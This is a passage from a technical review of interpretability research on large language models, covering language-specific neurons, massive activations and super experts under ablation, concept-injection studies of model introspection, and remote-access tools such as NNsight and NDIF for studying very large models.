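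LAPE = −Σ q(k) · log q(k)

A low LAPE (language activation probability entropy) score means that a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. For example, a neuron active on 60% of Chinese tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other six languages scores 0.47, while one equally active in all seven scores 1.95. The researchers selected the lowest-scoring 1%, or about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. To exclude neurons that are rarely active, they also required activity on more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language.

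The researchers then set the neurons for one language at a time to zero, which switched off about 5,000 to 6,200 neurons, or 0.2 to 0.3% of the model. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. The last column below gives the average score when the researchers switched off the neurons for each of the other five languages in the table.

| Language of the question | No ablation | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off |
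|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.60 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 3.22 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.70 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.49 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.63 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were switched off, while switching off random neurons made little difference. Switching off another language's neurons (last column) is a stricter control, because those neurons are also often active and tend to be in the same layers. This caused between a quarter and just over half as much damage as switching off the language's own neurons, so the effect is still selective, but less so than with the random control. French and Spanish are hard to separate, since the French score fell to 2.57 without the Spanish neurons, almost as low as without the French ones.

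For Llama 2 7B, the researchers measured how well the model predicted text instead of grading its answers. Switching off a language's neurons again worsened the model's predictions in that language and had little effect on others. Neurons in the larger models were more often specific to a single language. In the 70B model, the language-specific neurons are mostly in the second layer and the last few layers, with only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47.

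The neurons for a particular language seem to help Llama 2 70B read and write that language rather than understand the content. For example, with the neurons for Simplified Chinese switched off, the model still described reaching the summit of Everest, but in a mixture of Traditional characters and English.

Tang and colleagues also raised the neurons' activations to their average for the language of the question. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, and the share of Vietnamese questions answered in Vietnamese rose from 60% to 97%. Ablating the neurons and raising their activations both had the expected effect, which is better evidence for the neurons' role than the ablation alone.

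### Massive activations

The residual stream also contains a few numbers that the whole model depends on. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls each number in the stream an "activation", and calls it massive if it is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. Llama 2 7B has at most four massive activations, which occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 70B, massive activations can have values above 15,000.

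The researchers changed these numbers in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run as usual. The table gives average accuracy on five question-answering tests.

| Massive activations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 68.95% | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | 36.75% | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 68.94% | 71.92% |

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" does not repeat its ablation of massive activations on models of 70 billion parameters. An appendix shows only that these activations occur in Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B.

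In a related ablation on larger models, *House of Cards* (2024) sets a small group of "massive weights" in one early layer to zero.

| Model | Layer | Share of parameters set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2 of 32 | 0.0005% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 of 80 | 0.0001% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (8-bit) | 6 of 126 | 0.00004% |

This severely disrupted all three models, so large models are no less fragile in this respect. The experiment does not test whether an average would work as well as the original values, so the evidence that massive activations act as constants comes from the smaller models.

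The collapse probably happens because massive activations affect attention throughout the model. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy puts most of its weight on the tokens with massive activations. These tokens, called attention sinks, contribute nearly the same vector every time. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the MLP output that creates the massive activations in Llama 3 8B, and no sinks formed in any layer. Without sinks, heads presumably copy irrelevant information from other tokens.

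Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 whose heads had an extra key and value vector for this purpose. It performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and developed no massive activations. The model seems to need a constant that its heads can use as a default, but not these particular numbers. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the formation of massive activations to a single number in the input of one MLP.

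### Why a collapse can mislead

A drop in accuracy after an ablation shows that the task depends on the ablated part in some way, but not that the part performs the task. Accuracy on any task will fall if the ablation stops the model from processing text normally. If the researchers had tested Llama 2 7B only on science questions, they might have concluded that four numbers store its knowledge of science.

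When removing part of a model makes the model fail, replacing that part with its average value helps to show why. The average contains no information about the current question, so if the model works normally with it, the part was supplying a constant. If the model still fails, the part probably carries something that varies with the input.

Zero ablation cannot make this distinction. In Llama 2 7B, the largest massive activation averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so setting it to zero also moves it 18 standard deviations from its mean.

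A second control is to test other tasks. Removing a part that performs one task should affect unrelated tasks much less, just as removing language-specific neurons has much less effect on most other languages. A third control is to remove parts that resemble the target in size, layer and level of activity. Sun and colleagues found that setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm, but this changes the residual stream far less than zeroing the target activations does. A closer control would change other activations by the same amount as the targets.

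### Super experts in DeepSeek-R1

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in most layers with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts in each layer, and the model adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores.

Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, found that a few experts produce the massive activations in mixture-of-experts models. They call an expert a super expert if its largest output is among the top 0.5% across all experts and more than a tenth of the highest in the model, and if it is in a layer where massive activations form. They tested the effect of removing super experts from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and from the much smaller Qwen3 30B-A3B.

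| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts removed | 10 of 15,677 | 3 of 6,144 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.6% → 4.0% | 88.0% → 1.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.3% → 0% | 80.0% → 0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science, multiple choice) | 71.5% → 5.1% | 61.6% → 18.7% |
| Programming (a different test for each model) | 63.4% → 0% | 43.9% → 0% |
| Average of all five tests | 75.6% → 1.8% | 69.4% → 4.0% |
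| Average with random experts removed from the same layers | 75.5% | 69.0% |

Both models began to repeat themselves and continued until they reached the length limit. DeepSeek-R1's answer to one mathematics problem ended in a long string of "the". Su and colleagues interpret this as a complete loss of the ability to reason. The scores on GPQA Diamond suggest a more general failure. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.1%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so it usually gave no usable answer.

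The smaller model, Qwen3, kept some of its abilities on other tests. Without extended reasoning, its MMLU score fell from 77.8% to 56.0%, still well above chance. Its score on GSM8K, which requires a written solution, fell from 89.6% to 42.4%. The researchers did not report these tests for DeepSeek-R1, but its ability to predict encyclopedia text declined only moderately. Much of the collapse may therefore come from errors that build up over a long answer.

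The random controls show that removing ten experts does not usually harm DeepSeek-R1, but they are not closely matched to the ten super experts. Five of the super experts are shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router's choices. Each layer has one shared expert and 256 routed experts, so a random set of ten would usually contain no shared experts. Each routed expert processes only about 3% of tokens on average.

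An appendix describes a somewhat better control, in which removing ten experts with very large outputs from the last layer of DeepSeek-R1, including that layer's shared expert, did not make the model start repeating itself. The check was brief, and removing five shared experts from earlier layers would be a closer match.

In Qwen3, removing the super experts cut attention to the first token by about 90%. This supports the attention-sink explanation, but the researchers did not report the same measurement for DeepSeek-R1.

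Not every mixture-of-experts model has super experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) found none in two much smaller models, OLMoE and Moonlight, but confirmed two in a third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing those two left average accuracy on nine tasks at 58.0%, compared with 66.8% when two other experts from the same layers were removed.

Ordinary experts can be highly redundant. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time. This had little effect in the early and middle layers tested, but a clear effect in the last layer tested. Removing random experts is therefore a weak baseline for studies that remove selected ones.

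*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested whether removing a single expert has a selective effect. It removed an expert that the model uses for a concept, such as religion or clock times, and compared the result with removing a matched expert not tied to that concept. Removing the concept's expert did not reliably do more harm. Other experts may compensate for the loss of one, so a group of experts could still handle each concept.

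## Injecting concepts and asking the model to report them

In concept injection, researchers add a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether anything has changed. Todd and colleagues added function vectors in much the same way, but they could check the output against a single correct word. In concept injection, the model answers in free text, so researchers must decide which answers count as a successful report, and these decisions can greatly change the success rate.

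### Lindsey's experiment on Claude

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested Anthropic's Claude models, which are of undisclosed size. The main experiment has four steps:

1. For each of 50 words, run the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and save the activation at the last token before the answer. Subtract the average over 100 other words to get the concept vector v.
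2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials. Fix the model's reply as "Ok."
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From just before this question to the end of the answer, change the residual stream h at one layer to

h_new = h + α · v

where α is the injection strength.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, claim to detect an injected thought, and name the concept or something closely related. The claim had to come before the name or together with it, because a model that had already written a concept word such as "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

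Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. For Opus 4.1, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths of 2 and 4 worked better than 1 or 8. Each combination of layer and strength had 50 trials, so 20% is about ten successes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 11 to 33%. The true rate may be lower than 20%, because Lindsey picked the best combination after seeing the results.

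Several controls address simpler explanations. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to 20 unrelated questions with the correct answer "no". Random vectors had an effect only when their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, and then on only 9 of 100 trials. The model might also claim a detection just so it can mention the concept. Lindsey therefore tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of trials.

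Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model represents the fact that it has a certain thought, rather than just saying a word that the injection made likely. The model's answers to the yes-or-no question are indirect evidence of such a representation. Lindsey suggests the model may have a mechanism that reacts when activations differ from what the context would normally produce.

### No successes in 400 trials on Llama 3.1 405B

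In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, which ran in 8-bit precision on rented hardware. The researcher wanted to find out whether any large model trained to act as an assistant would show the effect.

| Part of the design | Choice |
|---|---|
| Layer | 84 of 126, two-thirds of the way through, as in Claude |
| Concepts | "love" and text in all capitals |
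| Strengths | 5, 10, 12, 15 and 18 |
| Prompts | a reconstruction of Lindsey's and one other |
| Trials | 20 for each combination, 400 in total |
| Controls without injection | 80 |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with criteria based on Lindsey's |

None of the 400 answers met all the criteria, and the model never claimed a detection in the controls. The reason for failure changed with injection strength. With the all-capitals vector, answers at strengths below about 11 were coherent but did not mention the concept. At higher strengths, the answers mentioned it, but in nonsense text that repeated "caps" dozens of times. A finer sweep around that point produced no answer that met all the criteria, and neither did tests at layers 70, 90 and 100.

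The researcher tentatively concluded that the effect depends on Anthropic's post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on text into an assistant. The experiment is too narrow to support this on its own. It covered only two concepts, and success in Claude varied by concept. Only half of the 400 trials used Lindsey's prompt, and every layer tested was in the second half of the model. The lower precision or a difference in the injection code could also have disrupted the effect.

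### The same model with an earlier injection

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts, injected at eight layers from 20 to 90. They also tested Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model. The table averages over the injection strengths in their main analysis (7 to 10 for Llama).

| | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen3 235B |
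|---|---|---|
| Highest rate of claimed detection | 31.7% (layer 30) | 53.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest rate of claimed detection | 4.3% (layer 70) | 3.6% (layer 80) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 12.9% (layer 30) | 13.9% (layer 70) |
| Lowest rate of correct naming | 0.7% (layer 80) | 1.3% (layer 80) |
| Claims in controls without injection | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 |

The independent researcher therefore tested Llama in the range of layers where the effect is weakest. At the 0.7% rate for layer 80, 400 trials would produce fewer than three successes on average, so finding none is unsurprising. The strengths were probably also unsuitable. Lederman and Mahowald found that coherence collapsed almost completely at strength 11, close to the strength at which answers became nonsense in the independent researcher's experiment. If the two scales are comparable, three of the five strengths the researcher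 used were too high. The null result is good evidence that the settings that suit Claude do not suit Llama, but it is not good evidence that Llama lacks the effect.

The two studies also scored answers differently.

| | Lindsey | 400 trials on Llama | Lederman and Mahowald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude 3 Haiku |
| Incoherent answers | count as failures | count as failures | left out of the total |
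| Concept named before the claim of detection | failure | failure | can count as correct |

Leaving out incoherent answers can raise the rate considerably. If 60 of 100 answers were garbled and 12 of the other 40 claimed a detection, the rate would be 30% of coherent answers but 12% of all trials. Lederman and Mahowald included settings at which as few as 5% of answers were coherent. They also told the judge to be very lenient about names, so that "animal" would count as correct for "deer". In one later experiment they searched for the word itself instead, because the judge was sometimes too lenient. Their 12.9% is therefore not directly comparable with the 20% for Claude, and stricter scoring would probably lower their figure.

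### Detecting a change without identifying it

The models often named the wrong concept, and the wrong names had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named "apple" in 74.8% of these cases and Llama in 21.3%. If the models could partly identify a concept, their errors should tend to relate to it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. The lenient scoring complicates this argument, since the judge would have counted many related errors as correct.

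Their interventions provide better evidence that claiming to detect a concept and naming it correctly depend at least partly on different things. When they replaced the model's initial "Ok." with the concept word, correct naming in Llama rose from 8.1% to 17.4% at layer 40, while claimed detection rose only from 28.7% to 36.5%. In Qwen, they also stopped the injection at the end of the question. The model claimed detection about as often as before, but mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been at layer 50 or later.

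Other controls show that some claims of detection are not about the model's own state. At many layers, a model with an injected concept reported an injection in another model about as often as in itself. Even at layers where this happened less, Qwen gave some false reports. With injection at layer 30 and strength 6, it reported feeling that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and it answered "yes" in 16.3% of cases when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question at the same layer.

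An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence that the model had direct access to its internal states. Lederman and Mahowald withdrew that interpretation after further tests on Qwen. The prompt about another model was longer, and a prompt of similar length about the model itself also led to few claims of detection at early layers.

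### Unusual prompts instead of unusual activations

A model might claim an injection whenever something about the conversation is odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding trials in which they changed only the text. In these "gaslight" trials, the prompt began with statements that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it.

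In the two-way setting, the model could answer only that the researcher had or had not injected a thought. It had to begin its answer with the number of its choice, so this part of the scoring did not require a judge. The table shows how often three of the models reported an injection.

| Model | Nothing changed | Activations changed | Only the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
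| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Llama 3.1 70B reproduced Lindsey's result, with very few false reports in ordinary trials and a higher detection rate than Claude's. But it frequently reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Qwen2.5 72B did not show the effect at all, so size alone does not determine whether a model shows it.

The two-way setting is difficult for the models because a prompt that demands constant talk about sushi is a kind of interference, and "injected thought" is the only option that comes close to describing it. Singh and colleagues added "prompt manipulation" as an option in the three-way setting. The results below come from one of the two wordings they tried.

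| Model and trial | Answer: nothing changed | Answer: activations changed | Answer: prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, nothing changed | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, activations changed | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompt changed | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, nothing changed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, activations changed | 91.2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
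| Qwen2.5 72B, prompt changed | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers changed its activations, Llama 3.1 70B attributed the change to the prompt almost as often as to the activations. This weakens the claim that its reports specifically track interventions on its internal states. Its average accuracy over the three kinds of trial was still about 45%, compared with 33% for guessing, and it reported changed activations more than twice as often when they had been changed as when only the prompt had. With the other wording, which Singh and colleagues used for their main results, its accuracy was near chance and it favoured the answer "activations changed".

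The choice of layer may have made the task harder. In the main runs, Llama 3.1 70B detected injections best at layer 2 of 80. The model has done very little processing by that point, so adding a concept vector to the residual stream is probably similar to adding words to the prompt. An injection in the middle layers might be easier to tell apart from a strange prompt.

Singh and colleagues do not conclude that the models lack introspection. A system that monitored its own states without knowing what caused them would fail this test, while a simple detector of unusually large activations could pass it without representing anything about the model's own processing. Their results show that success in the two-way setting is not enough to establish introspection.

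### Entropy shifts and concept leakage

*Introspection or entropy?*, a blog post about 14 open-weight models, proposes a two-step explanation for these reports. First, injection raises the entropy of the model's output, meaning that the model spreads probability more evenly over the possible answers. A model that would confidently say "no" therefore becomes more likely to say "yes". Second, the injection continues while the model writes, which also makes the concept word more likely. The post calls this concept leakage.

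To test the first step, the post uses the logit difference g = logit(yes) − logit(no), and compares how far injection moves it on two questions:

score = (change in g on the detection question) − (change in g on a factual question)

The right answer to each factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, is "no". The average score over the 14 models was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.16, so on average injection shifted the answers to both kinds of question by about the same amount. Scores for individual models varied widely, from +4.14 in Qwen 1.7B to −2.83 in Qwen 32B.

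A count of "yes" answers could miss this. Suppose, for example, that injection shrinks every logit difference to a quarter of its size.

| Question | g before | Chance of "yes" | g after | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −5 | 0.7% | −1.25 | 22% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −20 | almost 0% | −5 | 0.7% |

The model now answers "yes" to the detection question about as often as Claude succeeded. The control question still looks unaffected, although its logit difference moved four times as far. Lindsey's check with unrelated questions only counted answers, so it would not rule out such a shift.

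The post then reversed the factual questions so that the right answer was "yes". A general bias towards "yes" would strengthen the "yes" answers, while a loss of certainty would weaken them. Injection weakened them in several models, including Qwen 235B, but strengthened them in Mistral 123B. The post also injected one concept and asked about another, such as injecting "masquerades" and asking about "oceans". No model said "yes" significantly more often when the question named the injected concept. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detection carries little information about the concept.

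A loss of certainty probably does not explain all of the "yes" answers. Shrinking a negative logit difference towards zero cannot raise the chance of "yes" above 50%, but 53.9% of Qwen3 235B's coherent answers at layer 30 were claims of detection. Lederman and Mahowald also used the logit lens on factual questions in both of their large models. For most layers, injection left the ratio of "yes" to "no" at or below its normal value, whereas the post's explanation implies a rise. The two studies used different prompts, strengths and measurements, so this conflict remains unresolved.

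*Latent Introspection (2026)* removes the most direct route for leakage by switching the injection off before asking the question, so that only its effects on the stored keys and values of earlier tokens remain. The study still found that its main model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, could detect injections, and it includes limited replications on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Lederman and Mahowald object that the stored effects could make a concept more likely in the output even if the model has not recognized it as injected.

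### The role of post-training

The researcher who tested Llama 3.1 405B replied that the entropy account cannot rule out a special role for Anthropic's post-training, because none of the 14 models came from Anthropic. The researcher thought the decisive test would be to inject one concept into Claude and ask about another, which only someone at Anthropic could do. The post's author answered that large open models make false reports at about the same rate as Opus 4.1, but this is weak evidence because any model that answers "no" by default will have a low rate.

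There is good evidence that post-training in general affects these reports. The base models Lindsey tested, which had only been trained to predict text, were no more likely to report a concept when one had been injected than when none had. Versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals sometimes reported injections that had not happened, even though they shared a base model with the production versions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, similarly found that detection was strongest when the model answered as its post-trained assistant character.

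The claims of detection in Llama 3.1 405B are evidence against Anthropic's methods being unique, and nothing else here shows that they are. A mismatch test on Claude would show whether its reports depend on which concept was injected. Anthropic would also have to run that test on several versions of the same base model to isolate the effect of post-training.

### Layer, strength and wording

No single setting works across these models, even when researchers choose a layer by its relative depth. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, but layer 30 of 126 in Llama 3.1 405B and layer 2 of 80 in Llama 3.1 70B. It differed even within the Llama 3.1 family, although the studies used different prompts and injected at different tokens. A null result from one part of a large model is therefore weak evidence about the rest of it.

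Strengths are even harder to compare, because α multiplies vectors of different lengths. Singh and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 for the Llama models, but Lindsey did not, and neither did Lederman and Mahowald. A strength of 2 can therefore be a much larger change in one study than in another. Reporting the length of the added vector relative to that of the residual stream would make the studies easier to compare.

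The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the injection. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. In *Latent Introspection*, describing the intervention differently raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, and a search over many prompts, layers and strengths will favour combinations that did well by chance. Singh and colleagues reduced this problem by rerunning their best layer and strength with 250 samples per concept.

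## Remote access to the internals of very large models

Anyone can download the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B, but few research groups own a machine that can run it. The independent researcher who tried concept injection on this model rented the hardware, and Prakash and colleagues ran their belief-tracking experiments on a remote server. Since 2024, a shared service and several new tools have made this kind of work easier, though they suit some kinds of experiment much better than others.

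### How much memory the parameters take

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits, or two bytes, for each parameter. For Llama 3.1 405B this gives

405 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 810 GB

The model doesn't fit in the 640 GB of memory on a typical server for this kind of work, which has eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each.

| Model | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed | Memory at 8 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed |
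|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 2 | 70 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 11 | 405 GB | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion) | 1,342 GB | 17 | 671 GB | 9 |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 25 | 1,000 GB | 13 |

These are minimum figures, because the GPUs also need room for the activations and for the keys and values of earlier tokens. Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 need memory for all their experts, because the router may choose any of them. Experiments with gradients need even more memory, because the machine must keep the activations from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

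One way to fit a very large model into memory is to store each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory needed. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* quotes an announcement in which Meta explains that lower compute requirements allow its 405-billion-parameter model to run on a single server. The other way is to spread the model over several servers. This makes the experiment harder to program, because each GPU holds only a slice of many of the matrices. A patch that takes one line of code on GPT-2 may require collecting pieces of an activation from 16 GPUs, changing the activation, and sending the pieces back.

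### The models researchers had been studying

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, measured how far interpretability research lagged behind publicly available models. They started from the 411 works cited in a review of the field and kept 184 papers that studied the internals of transformers with public weights. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its MMLU score, where random guessing gives 25%.

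Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40%, a range that would include Chinchilla 7B but not Chinchilla 70B. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the surveyed papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

For models with no published MMLU score, mostly older ones, the researchers used the scores of models of similar size as estimates. The sample also depends on which papers a single review cited. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a tenfold gap.

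The reason for the gap is less certain. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that it persisted after capable open-weight models appeared, and they suspect engineering obstacles. Easier access removes those obstacles, but two other factors may contribute to the gap. A patching sweep takes far more computation on a large model, whoever owns the hardware, and researchers testing a new method may well prefer a small model whose circuits are already known.

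### Writing the experiment as a graph

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a Python library, NNsight, and a service called the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). NNsight lets researchers write an intervention without loading the model, and NDIF keeps large models in memory and runs the interventions researchers send. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million to set up the service.

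On a small model, researchers usually intervene with hooks, which are functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes its work. The hooks have to run on the machine that holds the model. NNsight's original design separates the two by recording the experiment as an intervention graph, a list of operations and the values that pass between them. If the model's own computation consists of values V and operations A, and the experiment adds values V′ and operations A′, two kinds of connection join them:

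getters ⊆ V × A′

setters ⊆ V′ × A

A getter passes an activation from the model to the experiment, and a setter passes a value from the experiment back into the model. Reading activations requires only a getter, while patching and ablation need a setter.

The combined graph cannot contain a loop. A researcher can therefore read layer 10 and change layer 20 in one pass, but cannot use a value read from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same pass, because the change would alter the value it came from. Back-patching, which Biran and colleagues used on two-step questions, copies an activation from a later layer to an earlier one, so it needs two passes. NNsight can bundle several passes into one request, which keeps the saved activation on the server between them.

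One of the code examples in the paper patches Llama 3.1 8B with nearly the same prompts as the example at the start of this report. In words, the program does the following:

1. Open a block of code with two prompts, one about the Colosseum and one about the Louvre, which the model will process side by side.
2. Inside the block, take the output of an early layer at the last token of "Colosseum".
3. Assign it to the same layer's output at the last token of "Louvre".
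4. Mark the model's final output with the instruction to save it.
5. After the block, look up the highest-scoring next token for the Louvre prompt.

The model's answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The patch takes one line of code, and the source run and the patched run happen in one forward pass. To run the same block on NDIF, the researcher adds `remote=True`.

### From the laptop to the GPUs and back

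With that setting, the experiment on a model such as Llama 3.1 405B goes through these stages:

1. The researcher's computer downloads a description of the model, with the name and shape of every part but no parameters. NNsight can use it to catch mistakes such as a vector of the wrong length before anything leaves the computer.
2. As the block runs, NNsight records each operation in the graph without carrying it out.
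3. At the end of the block, NNsight writes the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF passes it to the first of the model's shards. A shard is a process with its own GPU memory and its own slice of the parameters. This shard sends copies of the whole graph to all the others.
5. The forward pass begins. When it reaches an activation that the graph mentions, the shards put the full activation together from their slices, apply the researcher's operations, split the result up again and continue.
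6. The first shard collects the values that the researcher marked for saving, and the researcher's computer downloads them. The server deletes every other intermediate value once no later operation needs it.

Returning only saved values greatly reduces the amount of data sent to the researcher. After one layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the residual stream at one token consists of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at 16 bits. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens, the activations take up 21 MB for one layer and 2.6 GB for all 126 layers. If the researcher only wants to know how a patch changed the logit difference, the server can compute that and return 32 numbers.

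NNsight has since changed how it runs the code. In June 2025, NDIF released an early version that let researchers put any Python code inside the block, not just operations that the library knew how to record. According to its documentation, the library now extracts the code from the block and runs it in a separate thread beside the model. When the code needs an activation, the thread waits until the model has computed it. The basic workflow is the same, and the November 2026 version of NDIF's *nnsight* still uses `remote=True`.

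### Garçon, Petals and private clusters

Anthropic had a comparable system for its own staff by 2021. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that starts a server for a given model and automatically works out the number of GPUs. The model has named probe points where a researcher can attach a function. The function receives the activation at that point and can save it, return a replacement, or both. For instance, a two-line function can perform a zero ablation by setting one neuron to zero.

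Garçon also sends the researcher's code to the model, for much the same reason as NDIF. Elhage and colleagues give the example of finding the ten tokens that most strongly activate each neuron across millions of texts. The server can keep a running top ten for each neuron, whereas sending every activation to the researcher would make the job orders of magnitude slower. By the end of 2021, Anthropic used Garçon for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough for a single GPU, because using a server that was already running saved the time needed to load a model.

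Elhage and colleagues write that several users can share a Garçon server, because it stores each connection's results separately. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that every user needs a separate copy of the model, because Garçon runs arbitrary code and one user's code could interfere with another's. Both can be right, since colleagues at one company can trust each other's code in a way that strangers on a public service cannot. Newer versions of NNsight also accept arbitrary code, so a shared server running them needs some protection other than a graph's limited set of operations.

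In Petals, volunteers each hold some of a model's layers on their own computers. A prompt passes from one computer to the next, while the researcher's code runs on the researcher's own machine. To patch a layer, the researcher has to download the residual stream, change it and upload it again. With the 32 prompts above and a connection of 60 MB per second, the download and the upload would each take about a third of a second per patched layer.

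| | Private cluster | Garçon | Petals | NDIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who loads the model | the researcher | the researcher, with one command | volunteers | the service |
| Where the intervention runs | on the cluster | on the model's server | on the researcher's computer | on the model's server |
| What a researcher can change | any activation | activations at named points | the residual stream between layers | any activation |
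| Who can use it | the group that has the cluster | Anthropic staff | participants in the network | outside researchers |

### What the timing tests show

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 prompts, both on their own machine with four H100 GPUs and through NDIF. The table gives the times in seconds. OPT is an older family of open-weight models from Meta.

| Model | Own machine: loading | Own machine: patching | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: patching |
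|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Patching was slower through NDIF at every model size. Communication added a roughly constant 0.3 to 0.9 seconds, which matters far more when patching takes 0.02 seconds than when it takes two. NDIF saves time because users don't have to load the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that remote execution becomes worthwhile at about 3 billion parameters, although in their figures the total time was already shorter at 1.3 billion.

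This comparison counts one patching run for each time the model is loaded. A researcher with a private cluster would load the model once and then patch it many times. If n is the number of runs on Llama 3.1 70B, the two routes take equally long when

43.6 + 1.99n = 0.7 + 2.37n

which gives an n of about 114. A sweep over 5,200 heads and MLPs, with one run for each, would take about 2.9 hours on the private machine and 3.4 hours through NDIF. Bundling the runs into fewer requests should narrow the difference. NDIF's real advantage at this size is therefore for researchers who have no such machine, or who want to try an idea without waiting for one.

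The times also apply only when nobody else is using the model. In a test with up to 100 simulated users of Llama 3.1 8B, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled their requests one after another. A long sweep by one person could therefore delay everyone else's requests.

Another test compared NDIF with Petals on a single 49 GB GPU, so it did not involve a very large model. The two were about equally fast at running the model without patching, but NDIF was much faster with patching, as expected given the transfers that Petals requires.

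### The 405B pilot and later users

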